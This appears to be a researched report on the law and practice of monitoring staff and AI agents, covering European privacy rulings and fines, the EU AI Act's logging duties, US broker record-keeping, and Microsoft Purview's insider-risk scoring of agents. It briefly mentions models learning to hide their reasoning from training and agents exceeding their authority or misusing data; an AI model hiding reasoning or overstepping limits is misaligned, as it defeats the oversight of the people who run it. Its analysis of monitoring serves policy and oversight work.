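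Whether a less intrusive method is enough depends on the company's purpose. To stop leaks by email, the company only has to deny the agent permission to send email. To find out why the agent misquoted a colleague, it has to read the colleague's email and perhaps the agent's reasoning too. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) cites a simpler example from the UK's data protection regulator, in which an employer uses automatic webcam images to check that remote staff have started work. The employer could instead check log-in times and ask about any gaps.

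Courts must also consider how the monitoring affected the employee and whether the employer used the results for its declared aim. Bărbulescu lost his job, and the Romanian courts had not considered how severe a consequence this was. An employee may never be aware of it if engineers use the log to correct the agent's searches. But if her manager receives the draft and brings it up at her appraisal, even a perfect notice would not be enough to justify the monitoring.

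Finally, the employee needs safeguards. At a minimum, the employer should not be able to open the content of her messages unless it has warned her that it might, and she should be able to challenge the monitoring in court. For an agent's log, the company could also encrypt the text, require a second person's approval to open it, and record who opens it. With these precautions, logging the agent's actions would probably pass the Bărbulescu test, but opening the complaint without a specific suspicion would probably still fail it.

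### What data protection law adds

The Strasbourg factors matter mainly after an employee has gone to court. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies from the moment an employer starts collecting data, and regulators can fine an employer even if nobody has lost a job.

One of its principles is purpose limitation, which requires an employer to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not reuse it in ways that are incompatible with that purpose. A company that logs agents to investigate security incidents therefore cannot simply hand the logs to the personnel department for appraisals. This rule addresses the worry about function creep, but it is easy to evade if the stated purpose is vague, such as "security and business improvement".

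The employer also needs a legal basis. Private companies usually rely on legitimate interest, which requires that the interest is genuine, that the monitoring is necessary to serve it, and that employees' rights do not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as such an interest, so disputes are usually about necessity and employees' rights. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

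Employers can rarely rely on consent, although it looks simpler. Consent has to be free, and the EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that employees can seldom refuse, because they depend on the employer. Arnet's objection to consent at work is thus close to the official European position. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, which would leave gaps in a security log. And the employee in the mailbox example cannot consent for her colleagues.

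Her hospital appointments create a further problem. The agent's inference that she is ill would probably count as health data. The GDPR bans processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. The employer would therefore need an exception to keep the inference, even if it never wanted the information.

An employer must carry out an impact assessment before any monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the employer describes the monitoring, judges whether it is necessary and sets out how to reduce the risks. Article 88 of the GDPR also lets countries add more specific rules for employment. These can be much stricter than the GDPR, as they were for the Lombardy region.

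### Fines in France and Italy

On 19 December 2024 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000. The company had installed software on some remote employees' computers. According to Lewis Silkin, the software treated employees as inactive if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, and employees who did not make up the time could lose pay. It also took screenshots at similar intervals, much less often than the FDA, which took them every few seconds. The CNIL still found the screenshots particularly intrusive because they could capture private information.

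Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) explains that the company could not rely on legitimate interest because the software interfered disproportionately with employees' rights. The company had also given staff too little information and had done no impact assessment. Several people shared one administrator login, so nobody could tell who had looked at the records. The fine also covered cameras that recorded staff continuously, with sound, even during breaks. The CNIL kept the fine low because the company was small.

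The company used the software to measure working time and productivity, so an employer with a security reason might have done better on the balance of interests. The shared login would have been a breach whatever the reason. Even a real security problem does not justify every kind of monitoring. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the Paris department store Samaritaine €100,000 for hiding cameras in its stockrooms. The store was responding to a rise in thefts, according to *Hidden cameras* by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. French law allows secret filming in limited cases, but Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) notes that the store could not show that its system was temporary and proportionate.

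The European case closest to an agent's log concerns ordinary computer records that the employer had apparently never misused. In its *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), Garante Privacy, the Italian data protection regulator, fined the Lombardy region €50,000. The total included €20,000 for keeping email metadata for 90 days, €25,000 for keeping records of staff's web browsing for 365 days, and €5,000 relating to requests for technical help, some of which dated back to 2016. The metadata included each email's sender, recipient, time and subject line, but not its text.

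Lombardy had taken more care than most employers probably would. It split the browsing records between three suppliers. One held each computer's network address, another could match that address to a particular machine, and a third knew which employee used the machine. The region would combine the three only at a court's request or after a serious security alert, and no alert had required it to do so in the twelve months before it answered the inspectors. The Garante credited the region for this but pointed out that, with its suppliers' help, it could still find out who had visited which site. The records also included failed attempts to open blocked sites.

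The dispute over email depended on Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970, which requires employers to get a union agreement or official permission before using equipment that could monitor staff remotely. The statute exempts the tools that employees use to do their work, and Lombardy argued that email was one of them. The Garante distinguished the mailbox from the email log, which builds up automatically whether or not the employee is aware of it. Only the employer and its supplier control the log, and it remains after the employee deletes the message. An AI agent's log has all of these features and contains far more than a subject line.

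After a public consultation, the regulator issued guidance (Garante Privacy, 2024) that set 21 days as the normal limit for keeping email metadata without a union agreement, up from seven in an earlier version. Without an agreement, an employer can keep the metadata longer only if it can show that its own systems require it. Lombardy's administrators said they could not go below 90 days because Microsoft, which supplied the email system, had fixed the period. The regulator still fined the region. During the investigation, the region completed impact assessments and signed agreements with the unions. It continued to keep the metadata for 90 days, which the agreements had made lawful under the statute.

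The Garante required more than negotiation for the browsing records. It ordered Lombardy to cut the retention period to 90 days, anonymise any older records, encrypt the names of the computers' users and limit access to a few authorised people. When an alert occurs, the region must normally investigate a whole department before it looks at one person's computer. In an earlier case, in May 2021, the Garante held that even a union agreement does not permit indiscriminate monitoring. Global Referral Group describes the €84,000 fine against the employer in that case. The employer's constant monitoring came to light when an employee facing disciplinary action learned that the employer had tracked visits to Facebook and YouTube.

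All these sums are small for a large organisation. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) suggests that a private company would have paid much more than Lombardy, because regulators have tended to fine public bodies less. For an employer that relies on its logs, the order to delete them may matter more than the fine.

### Works councils and the Hamburg decision

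Several European countries give employees a collective say over monitoring, which partly makes up for the weakness of individual consent. In France, an employer must consult the works council, which staff elect to represent them, before introducing a monitoring system. German works councils have a stronger right, called co-determination, which Buse's *ChatGPT & co. at work* traces to Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act. An employer cannot introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. German courts have long applied this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way.

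In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court had to decide whether ChatGPT was such a technology. The employer, a medical technology manufacturer, had published intranet guidelines for staff who wanted to use AI, but did not require anyone to use it. Employees reached the tools through a web browser and had to open private accounts (Loschelder, 2024), which they paid for themselves (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council asked for an injunction to stop the employer from allowing AI until it had negotiated with the council.

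The court refused on 16 January. The employer had no access to the usage data, so it could not use ChatGPT to watch its staff. Bird & Bird, a law firm, reports that the court saw no risk of surveillance when employees used ChatGPT voluntarily through a browser. OpenAI might well keep records of what employees typed, but this did not put employees under pressure from their employer. The court also rejected the works council's claims under the parts of Section 87 on conduct at work and health protection. Schulke and Papke, in *Does the Works Council Have a Say When Employees Use ChatGPT*, describe the ruling as the first on the question. It came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so other courts may disagree.

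The mailbox example differs on almost every fact that mattered in Hamburg, because the employer supplies the agent, connects it to the employee's mailbox and keeps a log of what she asked for and when. A German works council would very probably have a say, whether or not the employer calls the log a security measure. The Hamburg arrangement kept employees' prompts away from their employer by sending them to an outside company under private accounts, but this also meant that if someone had pasted in a confidential design, the employer's security team would have had no log to check.

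### The AI Act's duties to log and to inform

The EU's AI Act requires some of the records that these privacy rules restrict. Its main logging duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, including AI for recruiting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour. Arthur Cox points out that the list also covers AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers.

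Article 12 says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people spot risks, follow how the system performs after its release and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at work. According to RTÉ's *Every click you make at work could now be training your replacement*, workers will also be able to ask for an explanation of decisions to which such a system contributes, and the maximum penalties are 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

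The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

An agent that drafts emails is not normally on the list, so even after 2027 the Act is unlikely to require a log in the mailbox example. If the company used AI to score employees from their agents' logs, the scoring system would probably be high-risk and need its own log. The Act also leaves open much of what a log must contain. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires certain details, such as the time of each use and the database searched.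 It specifies no such details for workplace systems and does not require employers to keep the full text of every prompt.

### When a log is both required and restricted

An Italian employer that uses AI in 2028 to allocate tasks according to how its staff behave would have to keep the system's log for at least six months under Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act. The log would also let the employer monitor staff remotely, so the Workers' Statute would probably require a union agreement. However, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has treated 21 days as the normal limit for keeping email metadata without such an agreement, and allowed Lombardy to keep identifiable browsing records for 90 days.

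Under Article 26(6) of the Act, the six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 2 leaves the GDPR intact and allows countries to keep rules that favour workers. But the GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so an employer cannot rely on it alone to justify deleting a log after a month. The most natural reading is that the employer must keep the log, while privacy and employment law determine what else goes into it, who may open it and for what purpose. The duty to keep a log can justify storing the events that Article 12 requires, but it is a poor justification for storing everything else the system processed.

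Official guidance on older kinds of log is similar, though regulators differ on time limits. The CNIL's 2021 recommendation on security logs suggests keeping them for six months to a year, which would satisfy the AI Act. Its security guidance also warns employers not to use such logs to count working hours. In Italy, Lombardy chose to keep its browsing records for 365 days, based partly on advice from other authorities and partly on studies of how security incidents develop. The Garante acknowledged this reasoning but cut the period to 90 days, allowing longer storage only for anonymous records.

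That compromise would be harder to apply to an agent's log. An employer can remove the names from a list of web addresses, but a complaint about a particular manager, a series of hospital appointments and a refused change of hours would identify an employee even without her name. The employer could keep a bare list of the agent's actions for six months and delete the text after a few weeks, but it would then lose some of the evidence that Chan and colleagues want logs to preserve, such as signs of a bias that appears only across many decisions.

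## Bankers' recorded messages and the extension of record-keeping to AI

Federal rules require US brokerages to keep their staff's business messages, including emails, for at least three years, have qualified supervisors review some of them, and hand them over when a regulator asks. In Italy, by contrast, employers normally can't keep even email metadata for more than 21 days without a union agreement. The US rules are an obvious model for anyone who wants full records of what AI agents do. But many bankers kept messages out of the records by texting on their own phones, and the fines for that came to more than $2 billion.

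### What brokers must keep

The main rule is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It dates from 1948 and applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade shares, bonds and other securities for customers or for themselves. *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the current text in the eCFR, requires a firm to keep all communications relating to its "business as such", including those it receives, copies of those it sends, and internal memos. The firm must keep these for three years, and they must be easily accessible for the first two. It must keep some accounting records for six years.

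The rule barely defines "business as such". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision, reads it broadly. FINRA's *Books and Records* page lists emails, texts, chats and interactive blogs as covered messages, and applies the record-keeping duty even when staff use another company's app.

Firms can keep electronic records in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. Under a second option, which the SEC added in 2022, they can instead use an ordinary system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, so that an investigator can recreate the original.

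The SEC, FINRA and state securities regulators can demand any of these records without first suspecting anyone, and the broker must produce them immediately. If an outside company stores the records, it generally has to promise the SEC in writing that it will not obstruct access, and the broker remains responsible for them. An AI provider that stored such records for a broker would face the same conditions. Banks helped design the log storage behind the 2026 dispute over AI logs.

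### How supervisors review the messages

Firms have separate duties to keep messages and to review them. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires firms to review correspondence and internal messages about their securities business for customer complaints, instructions, the handling of customers' money, and other subjects named in the rules. The reviewer must be a registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified and registered with FINRA, though the principal can delegate some of the work. For everything else, the firm decides how much to review based on the risk.

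Large firms use software to choose which messages reviewers read. A simple system searches for words and phrases, such as "guaranteed return" or "call my mobile", and adds a sample of messages that matched nothing. A machine-learning system scores each message by how closely it resembles earlier problem cases. A reviewer then reads each flagged message and closes the alert or passes it on. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The firm must also record who reviewed which message and when, and what it did about any significant problem.

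FINRA's position, quoted in Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014), is that firms may screen email with word lists, but each supervisor is responsible for any deficiency in the criteria. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms whose reviews still fell short because they sampled too few messages, ran no targeted keyword searches, or ignored messages in foreign languages in which they did business.

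FINRA's rule also bars supervisors from reviewing their own activities or reporting to people they supervise, unless the firm is too small to avoid it and documents why. The FDA had no such rule when it monitored its scientists, and one of the main readers worked for the center the scientists were accusing. But FINRA's rule is meant to keep supervisors from going easy on traders who bring in a lot of money, and it offers little protection to an employee whose supervisor is hostile.

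### The move to personal phones

In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million, with $125 million going to the SEC and the rest to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that its staff had often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email between 2018 and 2020, and that it had kept none of those messages. The staff included managing directors and senior supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the rules.

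The SEC then brought similar cases across the industry. According to an industry letter cited by the law firm Gibson Dunn, over 100 registered firms were fined a total of $2.2 billion. Nicholson's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* gives the same sum but counts more than 90 cases, perhaps because one case can involve several firms. Both sources count only SEC fines, so they exclude the $75 million that JPMorgan paid to the other regulator.

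These cases are good evidence that people who know their employer records one channel will use another, at least when it is already on their phone. They are much weaker evidence that the bankers had something to hide, since a banker whose client sends a WhatsApp message will probably reply on WhatsApp. The SEC punished the firms for failing to keep the messages and did not have to show that any message concealed a fraud. Still, a banker planning a fraud has the most reason to stay out of the archive, so the archive is most informative about people who are careless or have nothing to hide.

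The penalties did not end the practice. Nearly four years after the JPMorgan settlement, FINRA's report for 2026 described brokers who contacted customers through personal email accounts or other unapproved platforms without their firms' knowledge. It also found firms that failed to keep business texts. The report doesn't give the number of firms or brokers involved, so the fines may have made such messages rarer. The fines were also imposed on firms, although individual bankers usually choose which app to use.

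FINRA suggests that firms look for a sudden drop in an employee's activity on an approved channel, which may mean that the conversation has moved elsewhere. This check doesn't require access to the missing messages. To confirm the suspicion, however, the firm may want to look at the employee's own phone, so a rule about business records can lead an employer to see private messages to family and friends.

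The same thing can happen with AI. An employee who knows that the office assistant stores every prompt can ask a private chatbot instead. An agent has no personal phone, so its employer can close off unrecorded channels more easily. However, models can learn to hide their reasoning when training penalises what it reveals.

### What the rules require for AI

FINRA applies its existing record-keeping rules to AI and has not written separate ones. In 2024 it reminded firms that its rules are technologically neutral and that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or a machine wrote them. An email that an AI model drafts and a broker sends to a client is therefore an ordinary business record, as are a chatbot's messages to customers. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, explains that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications, or institutional communications,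 depending on who receives them, and that each category has its own review and retention duties.

It is less clear whether firms must keep prompts. FINRA's December 2025 report included a section on generative AI for the first time. The section lists practices that firms "may want to consider", including monitoring prompts and outputs. This "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", recording which version of a model the firm used, and having people check the results. Some commentators took this as a new duty to keep prompts. Archive Intel, which sells message archives to financial firms, points out that they were relying on one sentence in a list of suggestions. The company would gain from such a duty, so its reading is more credible than most vendors' advice.

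A firm may still have to keep some prompts. Rule 17a-4 covers communications that a firm sends or receives, and lawyers could argue over whether a question to an outside company's chatbot counts as one. If a broker pastes a prompt into an email to a colleague about a trade, the email is a business communication under the existing rule.

| Record | Position for a US broker-dealer in December 2026 |
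|---|---|
| A business email that AI drafts and a broker sends | The firm must keep it for three years |
| A chatbot's answers to customers about the firm's business | The firm must keep them; how it reviews them depends on the audience |
| Prompts and outputs that staff use internally | No explicit duty; FINRA suggests storing logs |
| An agent's actions | No general duty to log each step; FINRA suggests detailed activity logs |
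| An agent's chain of thought | No explicit duty; FINRA warns that agents' reasoning can be hard to trace |

FINRA's guidance on agents has become more specific since then. In its December 2025 report, FINRA warned that agents might exceed their authority or misuse sensitive data, and suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. In January 2026 it published a post on early uses of agents and asked firms how they were approaching the technology, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

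FINRA's next annual report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The report suggests keeping detailed activity logs for agents, limiting their access to the firm's systems and deciding clearly who can shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, making payments and changing customers' accounts, which may prevent more harm than the logs would.

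FINRA's one formal proposal in this area would relax the rule that a registered principal must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. Retail communications are written messages to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because AI can produce so many so quickly. Under the proposal, each firm would decide which messages need approval in advance, based on factors such as the complexity of the product and whether the message recommends an investment. Firms that did not check every message in advance would have to train staff and monitor whether they followed the procedures. The standards for the content of messages would not change.

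The proposal was still only a request for comment, with a deadline of 11 September 2026. It suggests that more machine-written text will not necessarily lead people to read more. To handle the volume, FINRA would let firms concentrate on the riskier messages and use AI to help review the rest, provided they test and monitor the tools.

The SEC had made no comparable change for AI records. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither appears to have come out by early December. A vague test encourages firms to keep everything, and a narrower one could reduce the number of AI conversations they have to keep.

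Some firms can already capture all of it. *Archive Intel ties compliance archive to Claude, other AI assistants* (Almazora, 2026) describes a product from the same company that played down the duty to store prompts. The product can copy employees' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into the archive for supervisors, and it lets financial advisers use AI to search the archive. Firms built these archives so that regulators could inspect them. Using them for everyday work may be harmless, and even useful, but it is a new purpose for the records and gives more people a reason to open them.

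### The industry's objections

The rules take time to follow even without AI. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025) reports an SEC estimate that about 3,300 broker-dealers each spend an average of 254 hours a year complying with Rule 17a-4, a little over six weeks' work for one person. The average combines small brokers with global banks, so it is a poor estimate for either.

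The main trade association, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), objects more to the breadth of the rules. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* asks the SEC to narrow the types of message that firms must keep, to drop the promise that cloud companies must file with the SEC, and to create safe harbours, which would protect firms that had taken specified steps to comply. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* says that the present requirements raise costs without a matching benefit to investors.

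SIFMA also complains that the SEC applied something close to strict liability, so that a firm with a serious compliance programme could still pay a large fine because some of its staff sent texts. ICI, the investment funds' trade body, has made a similar complaint. Its *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) calls the penalties on asset managers "vastly disproportionate" and praises the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for focusing on cases where investors suffered harm.

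The fines were large, averaging about $22 million per firm ($2.2 billion across 100 firms), and the cases did not depend on proof of any other wrongdoing. But a test of harm to investors would be hard to apply. When a firm has lost the messages, a regulator often cannot tell whether they would have shown harm, and a firm with damaging messages would benefit most from losing them. A safe harbour would be more defensible if it required firms to look for unapproved channels and act on what they found, since a written ban did not stop JPMorgan's supervisors from texting.

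Regulators have accepted parts of the industry's case. The audit-trail option gave firms an alternative to unerasable storage, and FINRA lets them review messages according to risk instead of reading every one. Reed Smith's *SEC signals modernization of off-channel communications, e-delivery rules* reports that Atkins told a House committee the SEC was examining its expectations for digital records. Gibson Dunn expects some resistance inside the agency, which updated the rule as recently as 2022 and has long defended thorough record-keeping. FINRA may also be slower than the SEC to change course, a contrast Sullivan (2026) draws in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*.

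### What the banking rules can justify

A broker's duty to keep messages comes with a licence to handle other people's money. Customers can lose their savings because of advice they cannot easily check, and the records help customers and regulators establish what the broker said. The rules are public, so brokers know before they take the job that the firm will keep their business messages. Outside inspectors can check whether the firm follows the rules. Most employers that monitor their staff have no such duty and no inspector, and can write or change their policy themselves.

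Recording bankers' messages is a strong precedent for keeping records when an AI agent does the same regulated work. If a human broker's advice to a customer should be archived, so should an agent's. Chan and colleagues suggest monitoring financial AI agents at least as strictly as the rules require for human traders, which seems reasonable. The precedent is weaker for an AI office assistant that books meetings and drafts memos, even at a bank.

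The banking rules also offer less precedent for reading messages than their reputation suggests, because they require a firm to keep a large volume of messages but allow it to review only a selection. They mainly cover messages that someone sent or received, so keeping an agent's unsent drafts and reasoning needs a different justification, such as finding out why an agent made a bad trade.

Suppose the employee in the mailbox example works for a brokerage. Her complaint about her manager probably has nothing to do with the firm's business as such, so the firm would have no reason under Rule 17a-4 to keep it. But if the firm archives every AI conversation because sorting them is too difficult, the abandoned draft and the inference about her health could stay for three years in storage that nobody can erase.

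## Microsoft Purview: one monitoring product for employees and AI agents

Microsoft Purview is a set of security and compliance tools for organisations that use Microsoft 365, the package that includes Outlook, Word and Teams. One of the tools, Insider Risk Management, originally scored employees on the risk that they would steal or leak data. Microsoft then extended it to the prompts that employees type into AI systems, and in 2026 to AI agents. An employer that already uses it on staff can use it on agents with the same administrators and many of the same settings. But an alert about an agent can also reveal a lot about the employee who gave the agent its task.

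### From files to prompts to agents

In 2020, Insider Risk Management dealt mainly with files and email. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Insider Risk Management Service* (2020) lists signals Microsoft was adding at the time, such as an employee downloading content from Teams or emailing an outside domain the employer had marked "unallowed".

Microsoft first extended its monitoring to AI through a related product, Communication Compliance, which searches messages for harassment, threats and confidential information. Microsoft (2024) offered customers a ready-made policy for applying it to Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Later that year, Microsoft announced that Insider Risk Management would detect risky use of Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise. *Mitigating insider risks in the age of AI with Microsoft Purview* (Borges, 2025) added Gemini, DeepSeek and the consumer version of ChatGPT to the list.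 These tools were still used to assess employees, whose prompts were now checked as well.

In November 2025, *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents* (Ranganathan, 2025) described risk indicators designed for agents. The next month, Microsoft began a preview and told customers that agents "operate like human insiders only with machine-speed data processing capabilities" (Microsoft, 2025). It postponed the full release from spring to summer 2026, and the feature's roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2025) has read "Launched" since 13 July 2026. Customers need a subscription to either Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 (Microsoft, 2026).

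### How the software scores an employee

To monitor staff, an administrator picks a policy template, the people it covers and the signals it counts, which Microsoft calls indicators. Purview starts scoring a covered employee only after a triggering event. In the template for data theft by departing staff, that event is a leaving date from the personnel system or the deletion of the employee's account.

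The software then counts the employee's actions. In Microsoft's example, ten events a day in SharePoint, its file-sharing service, raise the score slightly, twenty raise it moderately and thirty raise it more. The score also rises if the activity is unusual for that employee, if an earlier case ended in a finding against them, or if they are senior. A high enough score produces an alert for an analyst to review.

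Some triggers have nothing to do with data. Microsoft's template for data leaks by "risky users" lets an employer start scoring someone after a poor performance review, a demotion, or a message that software classifies as threatening. Microsoft reasons that stress at work sometimes precedes theft or sabotage, and that it affects the targets of bad behaviour as well as the people responsible. That is plausible, but it also means that a manager who writes a poor review may cause an employee to be scored just as the employee is about to complain about that manager. Managers at the FDA mixed a leak inquiry with a personnel dispute, and this template is designed to combine the two.

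In Microsoft's *Get started with insider risk management*, customers acknowledge that administrators can calculate insights into an employee's "behavior, character, or performance" and share them with others in the organisation. They also acknowledge that they must investigate fully themselves and not rely on the software alone. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the employer responsible for preventing function creep.

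### What the AI policies pick up

Of Purview's tools, Communication Compliance deals most directly with text. It checks each prompt and each response separately against keywords, patterns for sensitive information and machine-learning classifiers. If a prompt matches, the reviewer sees all of it. Employers can also review every AI conversation in the company by setting the review rate to 100% and leaving the conditions blank. Microsoft suggests this for employers who want "to get a feel" for how staff use AI, and warns that they could run out of storage.

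The "Risky AI usage" template turns similar signals into a score. It covers visits to AI websites, detected through a browser extension, and prompts and responses that contain sensitive information. It also covers prompt injection, in which someone gives an AI system instructions meant to make it misbehave. Microsoft designed the template for employees, but administrators can add some agents to it "the same way you would include a user", according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*.

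A separate "Risky Agents" policy scores only agents. Its triggers are:

- a risky prompt to the agent
- a response from the agent that contains sensitive information
- access to sensitive or high-priority SharePoint files
- a visit to a risky website
- sharing SharePoint files with people outside the organisation
- more activity than is usual for that agent in a day

Purview raises an alert when the agent's activity exceeds the policy's thresholds. The policy covers agents hosted on Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents with little or no programming, and on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. At the time Ranganathan announced the features, other companies' agents appeared in the customer's inventory but had no risk levels. The policy only detects problems, so customers need other controls to block an agent.

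In its 2024 privacy guide, Microsoft stressed that only an administrator can add an employee to a policy, and that the indicators stay off until somebody selects them. But it deploys the Risky Agents policy automatically, and customers who don't want it have to delete it. That default seems reasonable for software, which has no privacy to lose. However, the first trigger on the policy's list is a risky prompt, and employees often write the prompts. A company that never decided to monitor its staff's prompts could end up doing so because someone built an agent. In Europe, it might then have to notify its staff and give its works council a say.

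Microsoft stores the text of Copilot prompts and responses in the employee's mailbox, where the company can search it with eDiscovery, a tool for gathering legal evidence. The audit log records when a conversation took place and which files Copilot opened, but Microsoft notes that it does not include the text. If several retention rules apply to the same conversation, Microsoft keeps it for the longest period. These records consist of prompts, responses and references to files, so they probably don't include a model's chain of thought unless it appears in the response.

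### Who can see the name behind a pseudonym

By default, Insider Risk Management replaces employees' names with pseudonyms. In Microsoft's example, Grace Taylor appears to analysts as AnonIS8-988. This is meant to help analysts judge an employee's activity more fairly, because they have less chance to favor a friend or be harsher on someone they dislike.

Since mid-2026 analysts have also been able to read the prompts and responses behind an alert while the user's name stays hidden. Microsoft turned this on by default and told customers that it had no impact on users. *Microsoft Purview*, an article on the German technology site heise, compared the promise of more access with the same privacy to a square circle, and emphasised that analysts can lift the pseudonym. Access to the text may matter more than the ability to lift the pseudonym, since a complaint like the one in the mailbox example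 can identify its author without her name.

An authorised analyst can reveal the name behind an alert. Anyone who can change the product's settings can turn off pseudonyms for every employee with a current or past alert. This includes the product's own administrators and the company's global and compliance administrators, because Microsoft gives them the same permissions. Often neither step is needed to identify an employee, because names remain visible inside files and in the data attached to them. Alerts that the company exports to eDiscovery also contain real names.

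Microsoft limits these powers by dividing them among roles. Administrators write the policies but cannot open alerts. Analysts can open alerts, but only investigators can use the viewer that collects the related files and emails. Auditors can see what the others have done. A company can also restrict an investigator to, say, its German staff, but that restriction does not apply to the file and email viewer.

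But Microsoft also offers a single role group with all of these powers, including access to the audit records, and lets a company put its whole security team in it. A small team will be tempted to do that. Microsoft says investigators can also get a report on one employee's activity over a chosen period without adding the person to any policy. This is useful when a colleague reports something suspicious, but it bypasses the rule that scoring starts only after a triggering event.

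The main check on the people doing the monitoring is a separate log of what they view and change. According to Microsoft's *Review activities with the Insider Risk Management audit log*, nobody can turn it off, and it deletes its entries after 180 days. The log is a safeguard if an independent auditor reads it, but in a company that uses the single role group, the person who turned off the pseudonyms could also be the only person who reads the log. FINRA's stricter rules generally bar supervisors from reviewing their own activities. The 180-day limit may also be too short. The FDA's scientists learned in 2011 of monitoring that had begun in April 2010, and by then a log like this would have deleted its entries from the first months unless somebody had exported them.

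### What the complaint would leave behind

If the employee in the mailbox example used a Copilot Studio agent through Copilot, and her employer had turned on all the policies above, her complaint could leave five kinds of record.

| Record | What would produce it | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the audit log | Any conversation with the agent | The agent and the employee |
| Her request and the draft, stored in her mailbox | Any conversation with the agent | The employee, her manager and her two colleagues |
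| Alert about the agent | Health details in the draft, or an unusual amount of activity | The agent by name, the employee by implication |
| Communication Compliance match | An insult or threat that she quotes from her manager | The employee, under a pseudonym |
| Insider-risk score | Sensitive information in her prompts, if a trigger such as a poor review has already brought her into a policy | The employee |

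Only the alert is mainly about the agent, and even there the agent did what she asked. An analyst can see from her request why it was so active.

The Communication Compliance match is the most troubling. The classifier looks for harassing language, and a person who reports harassment often has to quote that language. A reviewer would probably see at once that she was quoting her manager and close the match, but by then the reviewer would have read a confidential complaint.

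### Why most flagged sessions would be innocent

Mistakes like that one are hard to avoid when software searches a very large number of sessions for something rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company's staff and agents run 10 million AI sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others.

The detector flags 99 of the 100 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 10,100 sessions, and about 99% of them are innocent. Lowering the rate of false flags would help much more than raising the catch rate, because a detector that caught all 100 harmful sessions would give reviewers only one more.

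| Detector (invented figures) | Harmful sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Innocent share of what people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 99% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | 91% |
| Wrongly flags 0.001% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
| 0.1%, then a second check that passes on 99% of harmful and 1% of innocent flags | 98 | About 100 | 51% |
| 0.1%, then a second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 98 | About 5,000 | 98% |

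A second automated check can help as much as making the detector a hundred times more precise, but only if it makes different mistakes from the detector. For example, if both models treat quoted insults as harassment, both will flag a complaint that quotes an insult.

At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, an employee who runs twenty sessions a day for 230 working days would have about five of their 4,600 harmless sessions sent to a reviewer each year. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harm is. If 10,000 of the 10 million sessions were harmful, about half of the flags would be correct. Screening therefore makes more sense for frequent problems, such as staff pasting customer data into chatbots, than for rare ones such as sabotage. The same calculations apply to AI providers that scan their customers' sessions for misuse.

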